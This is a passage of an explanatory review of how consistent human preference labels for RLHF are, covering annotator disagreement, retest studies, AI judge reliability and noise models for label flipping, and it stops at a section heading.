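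The agent transcripts are a real example of labels matching a majority more often than people match each other. Chang and colleagues created each pair by instructing an agent to behave better in one conversation than in the other, and labelled the one meant to be better as the winner. These labels matched the human majority on 73.3% of 150 pairs, while two people agreed with each other 67.6% of the time. That gap is within the margin of error. But after two AI judges had filtered out doubtful pairs, the labels matched the majority on 84.6% of the remaining 104 (confidence interval 76% to 90%). Agreement between people barely rose. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as kappa, went from 0.350 to 0.383, or roughly 69% agreement.

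Those labels didn't come from a model trained on human votes, so they don't show what a preference model can achieve. They do show that the rate of agreement between individuals shouldn't be treated as a limit. A developer who accepted that limit might stop working on a model that could still improve a lot.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why evaluators disagree, Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs for which people had picked different winners and at least one person had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's roughly 12,000. Evaluators had strong preferences in both directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 contains less disagreement because its creators had removed the samples where it was high.

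The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset. They sorted the causes into four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
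| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages in each column add up to about 160 because many pairs have more than one cause of disagreement. They also depend heavily on what users asked. Differences in how the responses refuse are a cause in a fifth of MultiPref's diverging pairs and none of HelpSteer2's, presumably more because the requests differ than because the annotators do.

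Evaluators may disagree because their tastes differ or because one of them has made a mistake. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the recipient. Preferring either response seems reasonable. Another user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group of integers (a number whose powers produce every member of the group). One response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and doesn't solve the problem. An evaluator who prefers that response because it sounds authoritative is mistaken.

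Evaluators can also disagree about what the user meant. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust and scalable database, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both pretended to be a server, but someone who wanted to practise database commands would clearly have preferred the second.

### Taste or error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than evaluators' errors. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear request influence more than 75% of disagreements. This is good evidence against treating every dissenting label as a mistake, but weaker evidence that mistakes cause little of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models tend to pick a winner about as decisively when evaluators disagree about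 a pair as when they agree.

A factor can be present in a pair without causing the disagreement. If a wrong answer is also the longer one, the pair can count under both errors and length, and the table doesn't show which made the evaluators split. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reasonable explanation will usually find one. Applying the same list to pairs on which evaluators agreed would be a useful check. If two-fifths of those pairs also differed notably in length, the 38% and 44% in the table would explain very little of the disagreement.

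The "errors" category covers flaws in the response, not mistakes by the evaluator. When a response contains a false statement, one evaluator may have missed it, or both may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered. The list has no category for evaluators who skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button, because researchers can't observe either from the responses and votes alone. The selection rule also excludes cases where two evaluators slightly preferred opposite responses, which is where a passing mood would most easily change an evaluator's choice.

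Classifying the causes of disagreement required judgment. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when their whole lists of causes had to match, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62 with credit for partial matches. They agreed more about the causes of disagreement than evaluators typically agree about the winner, but not enough to make small differences between categories reliable. The samples were also small, and with 100 pairs, a figure of 24% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

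Evaluators rarely cite style when they explain their own preferences. It accounted for only 5.9% of the reasons given in the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, whereas Zhang and colleagues judged that evaluators differed over format in 32% of diverging HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first covers preferences in general and the second covers only contested pairs. Evaluators may also think they are judging substance where the researchers see taste. For example, an evaluator who likes a long answer may call it "complete".

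Taste and unclear requests appear to play some part in most strong disagreements, and flawed responses appear to play some part in a seventh to a quarter of them. The share that comes from evaluators failing to notice something is unknown.

### Experts and people from different backgrounds

Expert evaluators should help most with cases like the number theory question. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) reports that human evaluators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, while a panel of AI evaluators agreed with them about 64% of the time.

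The experts who compared research reports agreed with each other only 71.4% of the time. If the same were true of the experts in the work by Yan and colleagues, an ordinary evaluator would match an expert about as often as another expert would, and the 70% agreement would not show that ordinary evaluators get three comparisons in ten wrong. This is only a possibility, because the tasks were different. To measure the value of expertise, researchers need to know how often two experts agree on the same pairs that the ordinary evaluators judged.

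*What Users Cannot See* comes closer to this design. In that study, a lay majority missed 40% of the endorsement that both trained evaluators had marked. Training probably helps people notice a specific feature, but that needn't make them agree about overall quality.

*Social Arena* also used experts to check ordinary evaluators, who had already received detailed guidelines and worked examples. On 152 comparisons, a randomly assigned evaluator matched the experts' label 83.6% of the time, even with four options, far above the 57% agreement between two evaluators in the main dataset. Part of the gap probably arises because three experts had labelled and cross-checked each comparison, which made their label a more reliable benchmark than a single evaluator's judgment. The guidelines and examples may explain some of the rest, but there was no group without them for comparison.

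Nationality, religion or age may also affect what people prefer. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that judgments of offensive language and social acceptability vary with people's background and identity. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the example of someone who describes the misery in some men's eyes and adds "Bless them!" Kraus and Kroll expect people's answers about whether this is religious speech to vary with church attendance, region and religious identity.

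One study asked people whether each of 50 contentious questions called for a subjective or value-based response. The questions came from PRISM, a 2024 dataset that Kirk and colleagues built to collect diverse perspectives on AI. The researchers recruited participants to resemble the users of one company's product, so they couldn't properly test whether a more diverse group would disagree more. All the participants had undergraduate degrees, spoke fluent English and lived in one of six mostly English-speaking countries. Agreement was low even in this fairly narrow group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, so differences between demographic groups can't be the only source of disagreement.

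The 2026 agreement figures don't isolate cultural differences either. *Social Arena* used roughly equal numbers of native English and native Chinese speakers, but its published agreement rate combines the two groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mix may bias the preferences. A direct test would give the same comparisons to several people from each group. If two Chinese speakers agreed 75% of the time but a Chinese speaker and an English speaker agreed only 60% of the time, background would matter. If both figures were 60%, differences in background would explain little of the disagreement, although a more diverse panel might still be fairer.

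### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think developers should preserve disagreement between evaluators instead of resolving it. Kraus and Kroll argue that the right choice depends on the task. They borrow a scale from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999) that runs from things anyone can observe to things people judge through their own beliefs. When evaluators count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, there is one right answer and any disagreement is noise. When they classify an ambiguous image, guidelines can settle most cases but not all. When they decide whether a remark is sexist, their experiences and values are part of the judgment, and Kraus and Kroll want developers to keep the full spread of answers.

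Forcing agreement on such questions can make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA group that classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to make its coders agree. They did, but their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would have accepted. The labels were consistent because the definition no longer matched what people mean by violence.

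People also appear to differ in stable ways. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and who explained each answer. Agreement between any two of them, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. One chose "neutral" most often, while another was the most likely to see a contradiction. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify which of the four had written a given label and explanation. After they reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, the classifier was right about 57% of the time from a single example, against 25% by chance. When they averaged 50 examples from the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

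This supports a narrower conclusion about preference labels than the title suggests. The classifier was given explanations as well as labels, and some people write longer sentences or use more quotations, so you could recognise them even if they chose their labels at random. The differences in how often each person used "neutral" are better evidence about judgment, but a stable habit can still be a mistake, since someone who misunderstands "contradiction" will misapply it consistently.

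One objection to preserving disagreement is that some evaluators are careless. Kraus and Kroll accept this and reject the view that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid. In their study, 6 of 86 participants failed an attention check. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken links, which they could have caught by clicking.

We can estimate how much disagreement carelessness could explain by supposing that a share c of answers are random and that everyone who pays attention agrees perfectly. Two answers then both come from attentive people with probability (1 − c)², which is also the value of kappa. If 7% of answers are random, about the share of participants who failed the attention check, kappa is still 0.86. For kappa to fall to the 0.41 found for research reports, more than a third of the experts' answers would have to be random. That seems unlikely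 for people with advanced degrees whose task was to read and compare two reports.

Careless answers aren't always random. If tired evaluators all choose the longer report without reading it, they will agree with each other, and their carelessness will raise kappa. The level of agreement is therefore a poor test of whether evaluators were careful.

Uncertainty evidently accounts for some of the disagreement between evaluators. In the study of agent transcripts, two evaluators who both said they were certain agreed 78% of the time, compared with 61% when at least one was unsure. But the certain evaluators still disagreed on 22% of comparisons, either because they cared about different things or because one of them was wrong.

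Kraus and Kroll's scale is also hard to apply to an ordinary preference label, because "which response is better?" can combine several kinds of question. In the earlier example of the sprained ankle, a doctor could check whether the advice is medically sound, but the choice between a brisk and a cautious tone is partly a matter of taste. A developer who takes the majority vote may discard a reasonable preference about tone, while one who keeps every vote as a legitimate preference will also keep the votes of people who didn't notice that the advice was wrong.

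## Whether the same comparison gets the same answer twice

Asking evaluators the same question twice helps to separate disagreement from noise. Showing an evaluator the same two responses a few days later tests repeatability. Giving the responses to new evaluators under the original procedure tests reproducibility. Labels can be repeatable without being reproducible, or the reverse. Someone who always favours longer answers will repeat her choices, but a new panel with other tastes won't reproduce them. If a thousand people each waver between A and B, many may change their answers the second time, yet the group can still split almost the same 60–40.

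### Asking the same person again

The most direct test of a preference label comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered information about them. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once put to ChatGPT. The same model wrote both, but it had access to the participant's personal memories for only one. Participants could call either response "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

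They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% (34 of 46) when the first preference was strong and 59% (17 of 29) when it was slight.

The other 32% include moves to "about the same" as well as reversals. All 75 comparisons began with a preference for one side, so a participant who later called the two sides about the same counted as having changed her answer. Counting ties as changes also lowers the match rate expected from guessing. If 18% of second answers had been ties, as in the study's usable judgments overall, and the rest had been random, only 41% would have matched. The participants clearly weren't guessing, but about a third of their preferences had disappeared or reversed within three days.

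If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 57% to 77%. The real uncertainty is larger because only ten people made the comparisons, and one or two erratic participants could have pulled the figure down. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but its margin of error is about 22 points, so it could be chance. The researchers still relied on it when they set aside the slight preferences and tested their models on the 291 strong ones.

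Three days is short enough for people to remember some of their choices, which would make them look more consistent than they are. But some changes may have been reasonable. Someone planning a trip may want restaurant tips on Tuesday and care much less about them by Friday. The researchers had also picked pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference. Under ordinary instructions, participants were almost evenly split, preferring the response with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42% of the time. People would probably be more consistent about pairs in which one answer was plainly wrong.

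Two different people agreed 68% of the time in the study of agent transcripts and 71% in the study of research reports. These rates can't be compared directly with how often people agree with themselves, because those studies used different material and offered no ties. A developer would need both rates for the same pairs to tell whether people disagree with each other more than with themselves.

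Other tasks give higher repeat rates. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), evaluators rated some pairs of responses again after a long delay and in reversed order, and no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. But they rated features such as form and meaning, and apparently not their preference between the responses. The one-point allowance is also generous, since two ratings picked at random from that scale fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

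People seem to repeat their own judgments most reliably when written rules settle the answer. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice, and the two passes agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that one scholar marking up the grammar of medieval Latin documents made the same decision at least 99% of the time when a phrase came up again weeks or months later. It cautions that consistency is easiest on repeated phrases and that a second expert might not have made the same decisions. Each figure comes from one person, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that preference labels change partly because "which do you prefer?" gives the evaluator no rule to apply.

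### Answers without a preference behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, many of their answers were almost unrelated. He concluded that these people had no opinion and had answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in RLHF preference data, and they sort evaluators' answers into four kinds.

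| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The evaluator has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | The evaluator builds a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The evaluator misreads the response or the task | Fix the task or screen evaluators |
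| Genuine preference | The evaluator has a real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it |

A constructed preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an evaluator who would choose A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference, and that a developer can defend training on it. The Bradley–Terry model was built for such cases. The researchers object to treating non-attitudes the same way, because the evaluator then has no preference for the reward model to learn. They also object when an evaluator's choice depends on the wording or the order of presentation, since the reward model may learn to respond to wording or order.

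The first test uses PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One participant saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 and then at 15.

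Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case of constructed preference, a participant scored the same neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 the other. The answer could reasonably be called balanced or evasive, and the participant may have seen it differently each time. In one of the artifacts, the chatbot only repeated the user's question, and the participant scored this 47 one time and 1 the other.

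The second test uses PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

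The researchers divided the PluriHarms participants by how consistent they were. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the inconsistent participants reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

### How much these tests establish

Both datasets contain ratings, while most preference labels record a choice. Someone who scores two greetings 10 and 12 on Monday and 95 and 97 on Friday has used the scale very differently but rated the same greeting higher both times. That kind of drift doesn't affect a comparison, so we can't work out from the ratings how often a pairwise label would change.

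The 44 PRISM cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for having large gaps. The 57% is a share of inconsistent cases, and nobody knows what share of all repeated ratings those cases make up. The classification also depended heavily on the topic. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about an exchange, and they classified all 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude. The PRISM cases therefore give little support to the paper's larger claim that missing preferences are common on the value questions that matter most for alignment.

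A more basic problem is that the estimates of how often people are inconsistent conflict. For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were at least 15 points apart, but that the median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. The two figures may come from different sets of pairs. An appendix applies the same similarity threshold to a set of 43,933 pairs and finds 54.9% of them inconsistent, which is close to the median. The pooled rate would also fall below the median if participants with many pairs were unusually consistent, but this seems less likely.

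That larger set appears to match pairs by prompt alone, and PRISM participants often scored several models' responses to one prompt. A participant who gives a good response 80 and a bad one 40 isn't being inconsistent. Even in the smaller set, 70 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt but different responses. The 56.4% therefore doesn't show that a typical evaluator contradicts herself more than half the time.

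The 35.7% inconsistency rate in PluriHarms has a similar flaw. It counts every gap of at least 15 points across seven pairs of requests, although the researchers judged that four of the pairs differed in harmfulness. By their later classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from participants who had correctly rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher.

The remaining three pairs differed only in wording. Ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions for 5% of participants on a harmless question about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% on a question about security research, and 24% on the reactor question. For security research, the individual differences cancelled out, and the two versions averaged 48 and 49. For the reactor, they averaged 80 and 65, and asking more people would not remove that difference. The evidence that wording shifts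 the average therefore comes from one pair, and a reader could argue that ignoring alarms sounds more like sabotage than maximising power does.

The filtering result depends on an unusual definition of inconsistency. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random

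No participant had to rate the same request twice. Someone who rates every request about weapons 90 and every request about money 20 scores zero, which is perfect consistency. If another participant rates a bomb recipe 100 and a question about a museum's sword collection 5, she counts as inconsistent, although she may simply have read the requests more carefully. The 13-point gap shows that people whose ratings follow the theme closely are also stricter, but their ratings are not necessarily more genuine.

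Removing any half of the participants would also have changed some verdicts. If 52 of 100 people call a request harmful, a random 50 of them will have a majority the other way more than a quarter of the time. The researchers ran a simulation that drew five participants at a time. In it, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. We would need the count for random halves to interpret these numbers. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is an open question whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

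Carelessness could explain some of the PRISM cases, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. They have shown that some people give very different scores to identical text, but their data don't show how often this happens. For pairwise choices, the 68% retest remains the better guide, even though it was small.

### Asking new people

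In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, half from each part. The majority verdict contradicted the original label for 25% of pairs and was that both responses were bad for another 25%. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46.

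The rate of contradiction is higher if you leave out pairs without a winner. The new panel picked a winner in at most three-quarters of the pairs, so it reversed at least a third of the labels in those pairs. This is close to the 37% disagreement that Anthropic itself found between its researchers and crowdworkers in 2022.

The procedure had changed, so this wasn't a strict test of reproducibility. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to choose a winner in their own conversations, so they knew what they had hoped to hear. The new evaluators were RLHF researchers who read the conversations afterwards and could say that both responses were good or both were bad. With 160 pairs, the 25% also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Some contradictions do look like plain mistakes in the original labels. In one conversation, a crowdworker who had already heard about board games asked for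 other date ideas, then chose a reply offering more board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

Forcing evaluators to choose one response may contribute as much to inconsistent labels as using different evaluators does. Yeh and colleagues argue that when both responses give harmful or false advice, a forced choice makes people pick at random or decide based on a trivial detail. Such labels would be hard to reproduce even with the original evaluators.

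Research on language inference, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, shows that new labellers can disagree about items that earlier labellers agreed on unanimously. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) included 12 such items from an older dataset as quality checks, but the new labellers disagreed about those too. Labellers could choose several labels if they were unsure but chose only one 83% of the time, so the variation came mostly from people who each had a clear answer but disagreed with one another. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), a later paper on the same data, reports that in about 13% of cases people who gave the same label had understood the text differently.

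Chance partly explains why a small panel can be unanimous about an item that a larger panel disagrees on. If 90% of people would give an item the same label, five people chosen at random will be unanimous 59% of the time, but a larger panel will probably include someone who disagrees. A developer who keeps only the preference labels on which a small panel was unanimous will therefore overestimate how often new people would agree with those labels.

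### How many evaluators a stable answer takes

If one person's answer is unstable, a developer can average several people's answers. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how much this helps. About nine people rated each response on a slider from 1 to 100, using 100 prompts from PRISM with two responses each. The reliability of one person's rating was 0.241 (95% confidence interval 0.170 to 0.299), so differences between the responses accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. The rest came from who was rating and from chance.

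The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability r of one rating:

reliability of the average of k people = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.241, it gives the following.

| People per response | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
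| 29 | 0.90 |

A developer needs 4 people for a reliability of 0.5 and 9 or 10 for a reliability of 0.75. Broukhim and colleagues found a reliability of 0.738 for their panels of about 9, as the formula predicts. At the ends of the confidence interval for r, a reliability of 0.75 would take 8 people or 15.

Preference datasets usually have smaller panels. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and the research reports had three to five people judge each item. If their individual judgments were as reliable as those in the table, the averages would have a reliability between 0.49 and 0.61.

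Pairwise choices could need more or fewer people than this. The slider figure counts differences in evaluators' harshness as error, and comparisons remove those differences. But it also counts success at telling a good answer to one prompt from a bad answer to another. Two answers to the same prompt may differ much less, which would make them harder to tell apart.

For broad questions, pooled answers can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot responses, split its human judgments randomly into halves and used each half to estimate people's preferences about advert placement. The reliability was 0.966 for unlabelled adverts and 0.975 for labelled ones. A developer deciding where to put adverts could rely on that average, but individual judgments may still be unreliable. Both halves also came from the same study, so the test can't show that a new group of people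 would give the same result.

Adding more raters won't help if a change in procedure changes what they respond to. Broukhim and colleagues also had about nine other people listen to each response read aloud by speech software. The listeners' ratings were at least as reliable as the readers' (0.806 for the panel average). Yet the two panels rated the same response higher on average for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. They agreed more often when the difference between the responses was large. Readers also rewarded length more than listeners did.

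### Labels that outsiders can't repeat

To reproduce a set of preference labels, you would need the prompts, both responses, the order in which evaluators saw them, the instructions and a description of the evaluators. To check repeatability from published data, you would also need individual labels with a code for each evaluator. Ghafouri and colleagues say they used PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the data needed for such tests, and the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

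Public preference data is scarce. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are far fewer open datasets for preference training than for supervised fine-tuning, and that most are in English. The data developers publish can also make labels look more consistent than they were. HelpSteer2's first release left out the samples with high disagreement, so its labels would have been easier to reproduce than the full set its creators collected. Companies tend to reveal even less about their own products. OpenAI was unusually open in reprinting part of its InstructGPT guidance.

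Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold data. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged responses that drew on their own lives, and the researchers avoided uploading the participants' full chat histories. New evaluators couldn't have reproduced those labels anyway, since a stranger can't tell whether someone wants a chatbot to mention their divorce. The only way to test whether such personal preferences are consistent is to ask the same person again.

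A developer can test privately, and at little cost, whether evaluators repeat their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each evaluator 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five evaluators judge 2,000 items each for a total of $5,000, and repeating 5% of the items, or 100 per evaluator, adds $250. If evaluators repeat about 70% of their choices, the margin of error is nine percentage points for each evaluator and four for the whole group. The developer could publish the group's repeat rate, which outsiders currently have to guess, without releasing any prompts.

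### Are AI judges more reliable?

AI judges give steadier answers than people. In the news-topic study, GPT-4o's two rounds of labels had an alpha of 0.93, compared with the human's 0.80. AI judges also agree with one another more than people do. Jin and colleagues had three doctoral students and six language models judge 300 pairs of responses in Chinese. Any two students agreed 77% to 80% of the time, and any two models agreed 90% to 96% of the time.

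A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still useless. If it always picks the first response, it will give the same answer every time, but swapping the order will change which response it prefers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 models over 541,000 judgments, found that high repeatability often hid a severe bias toward one position. Agreement between models has the same weakness, because models that share a bias can agree on the wrong winner.

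Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two open models score 300 responses three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine human evaluators, and LLaMA overrated the responses by an average of 23 points out of 100. The study deserves limited weight, because both judges are old and small, and a very weak model wrote the responses. The human ratings are also strangely uniform, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of evaluators, far higher than you would expect from the other studies of human judgment.

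Consistency is still useful. A developer who discovers that a judge always adds 23 points can subtract them, and one who suspects a position bias can run every comparison in both orders. Both repairs require first testing the judge against something other than itself. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes such a test in an audit that measures a judge's accuracy separately from how often its verdict flips when the order of the responses is swapped.

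Predictions of people's preferences have to be checked against people's own judgments, even though those judgments are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who came back after three days kept 74% of their strong preferences. A simple model trained on other participants' strong preferences predicted which response a participant strongly preferred 72.8% of the time. An AI judge that could see the participant's memories picked that response 59.6% of the time, and it chose responses that used those memories far more often than participants did. Labels from people who would have changed some of their answers within the week were therefore still a better guide to what users wanted than the AI judge's own choices.

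## Noise in preference data: models, measured rates and effects on training

If evaluators change about a third of their answers within three days, a preference dataset must contain many labels that the same people wouldn't give again. To measure how much such labels harm training, researchers usually take labels they treat as correct, corrupt some by a known rule, and train on the result. Their findings depend on the rule and on how many labels they corrupt.

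### Three models of a wrong label

The simplest model assumes that each pair has a correct label and that the dataset records the opposite label with a fixed probability e. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build their theory on this model and call e the flip rate. This rate is the same whether the two responses are nearly identical or one is clearly better.

In the second model, people make more mistakes when the responses are close in quality. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) adds a noise parameter, γ, to the Bradley–Terry model. The chance of choosing the better response is σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference in true reward and a larger γ means a more erratic evaluator. With γ = 1, the evaluator picks the worse response 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and 5% of the time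 if it is 3.

The third noise model covers labels from a stand-in for the true reward, such as a trained reward model. Gao and colleagues add a random error to each response's true reward and choose the response with the higher total. Close pairs are again the most likely to be mislabeled, because a small error can reverse them. A real reward model also repeats its errors, since it normally gives a response the same score every time.

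Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that a fixed flip rate is unrealistic, because the chance of an error depends on what the evaluator is reading. They instead let the flip rate vary from pair to pair with the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the model's own rewards for the two responses.

Noise means different things in these models. Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy whenever it goes to the response with the lower true reward, so if 60% of people would choose A, the other 40% of labels are noise. But the Bradley–Terry model needs those labels to estimate that the reward gap is 0.41 rather than 3. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless counterparts, although all of them were drawn exactly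 as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

Random flips on top of that do distort what a model learns. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that if a share P of clean labels would go to A, DPO trained on flipped labels learns

P + e × (1 − 2P)

For P = 0.9 and e = 0.2 this is 0.74, so the reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. A still gets the higher reward as long as e stays below 0.5, but the model scores a clear choice as a fairly close one.

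### From repeated answers to a flip rate

Repeated answers allow a rough estimate of e. Suppose an evaluator makes a mistake with probability e each time she sees a pair, and her second answer doesn't depend on her first. She gives the same answer twice if she is right both times or wrong both times, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

which means that e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. The 68% repeat rate from the three-day retest gives e = 0.20, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A third of the answers changed, but only a fifth of the labels need be wrong, because one mistake in either round is enough to produce a change. The confidence interval for the repeat rate, 57% to 77%, corresponds to a flip rate between 31% and 13%. The retest also allowed ties, which the formula leaves out.

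The formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. If evaluators instead never erred on 36% of pairs and guessed at random on the other 64%, they would still repeat 68% of their answers (36% plus half of 64%), but 32% of the labels would be wrong. If errors are independent and evaluators are right at least half the time on every pair, a 68% repeat rate is compatible with any average flip rate from 20% to 32%.

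Independence is the more doubtful assumption. The formula underestimates an evaluator's errors if she falls for the same false answer twice or remembers her first choice. It overestimates them if she changed her mind for a good reason.

The formula can't separate error from taste when applied to agreement between different people, which researchers report much more often. In the sprained-ankle example, 60% of evaluators always prefer the brisk answer and 40% always prefer the cautious one. Two evaluators chosen at random agree 52% of the time, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 0.40. This counts the whole minority as mistaken, although each of them would give the same answer again. For the research reports, where experts agreed 71.4% of the time, the formula gives 0.17, and we can't tell from the agreement rate how much of that is error and how much is taste.

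### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Papers on noise-resistant training often open with the claim that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy. The usual source is Gao and colleagues, who collected noise rates from earlier work. Nine of the ten entries in their list are about AI judges and reward models. The only entry about human labels gives a noise rate of 19% to 37% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for testing chatbots.

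Gao and colleagues attribute the human figure to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and describe it as the share of crowd workers' preferences that are noisy. But Zheng and colleagues didn't measure a noise rate, and their 58 evaluators were mostly graduate students, not typical crowd workers. The evaluators compared answers from six models. On the first question of each conversation, two people agreed 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them. Subtracting these figures from 100 gives 19 and 37, so the range is how often two people disagreed, with ties excluded at the low end and included at the high end.

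The rate at which two people disagree also differs from the error rate of either. Even if every disagreement without ties came from a slip, the 81% agreement would imply that each person slips about 11% of the time, because either could have caused the disagreement. The 15% to 34% entry for AI judges on MT-Bench matches the same subtraction from 100%, applied to agreement between GPT-4 and people.

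As other papers repeated the claim, they turned disagreement among graduate students into a general error rate for preference data. *ROPO* (Liang et al., 2024) says that many studies have observed noise at these levels, whether the labels came from people or language models. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu et al., 2025) says that 20% to 40% of pairs "may be corrupted or inconsistent". *PORT* (2026), which cites *ROPO*, says that this share of labels contains "labeling errors".

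*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a lower range of flip rates, 5% to 20%, for most real data, but cites no measurement to support it. The true rate for many datasets could still be between 20% and 40%. The three-day retest suggests a rate near the bottom of that range, but it had only ten participants. Widely used datasets generally lack the repeated judgments needed to calculate a flip rate.

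### What simulated noise does to training

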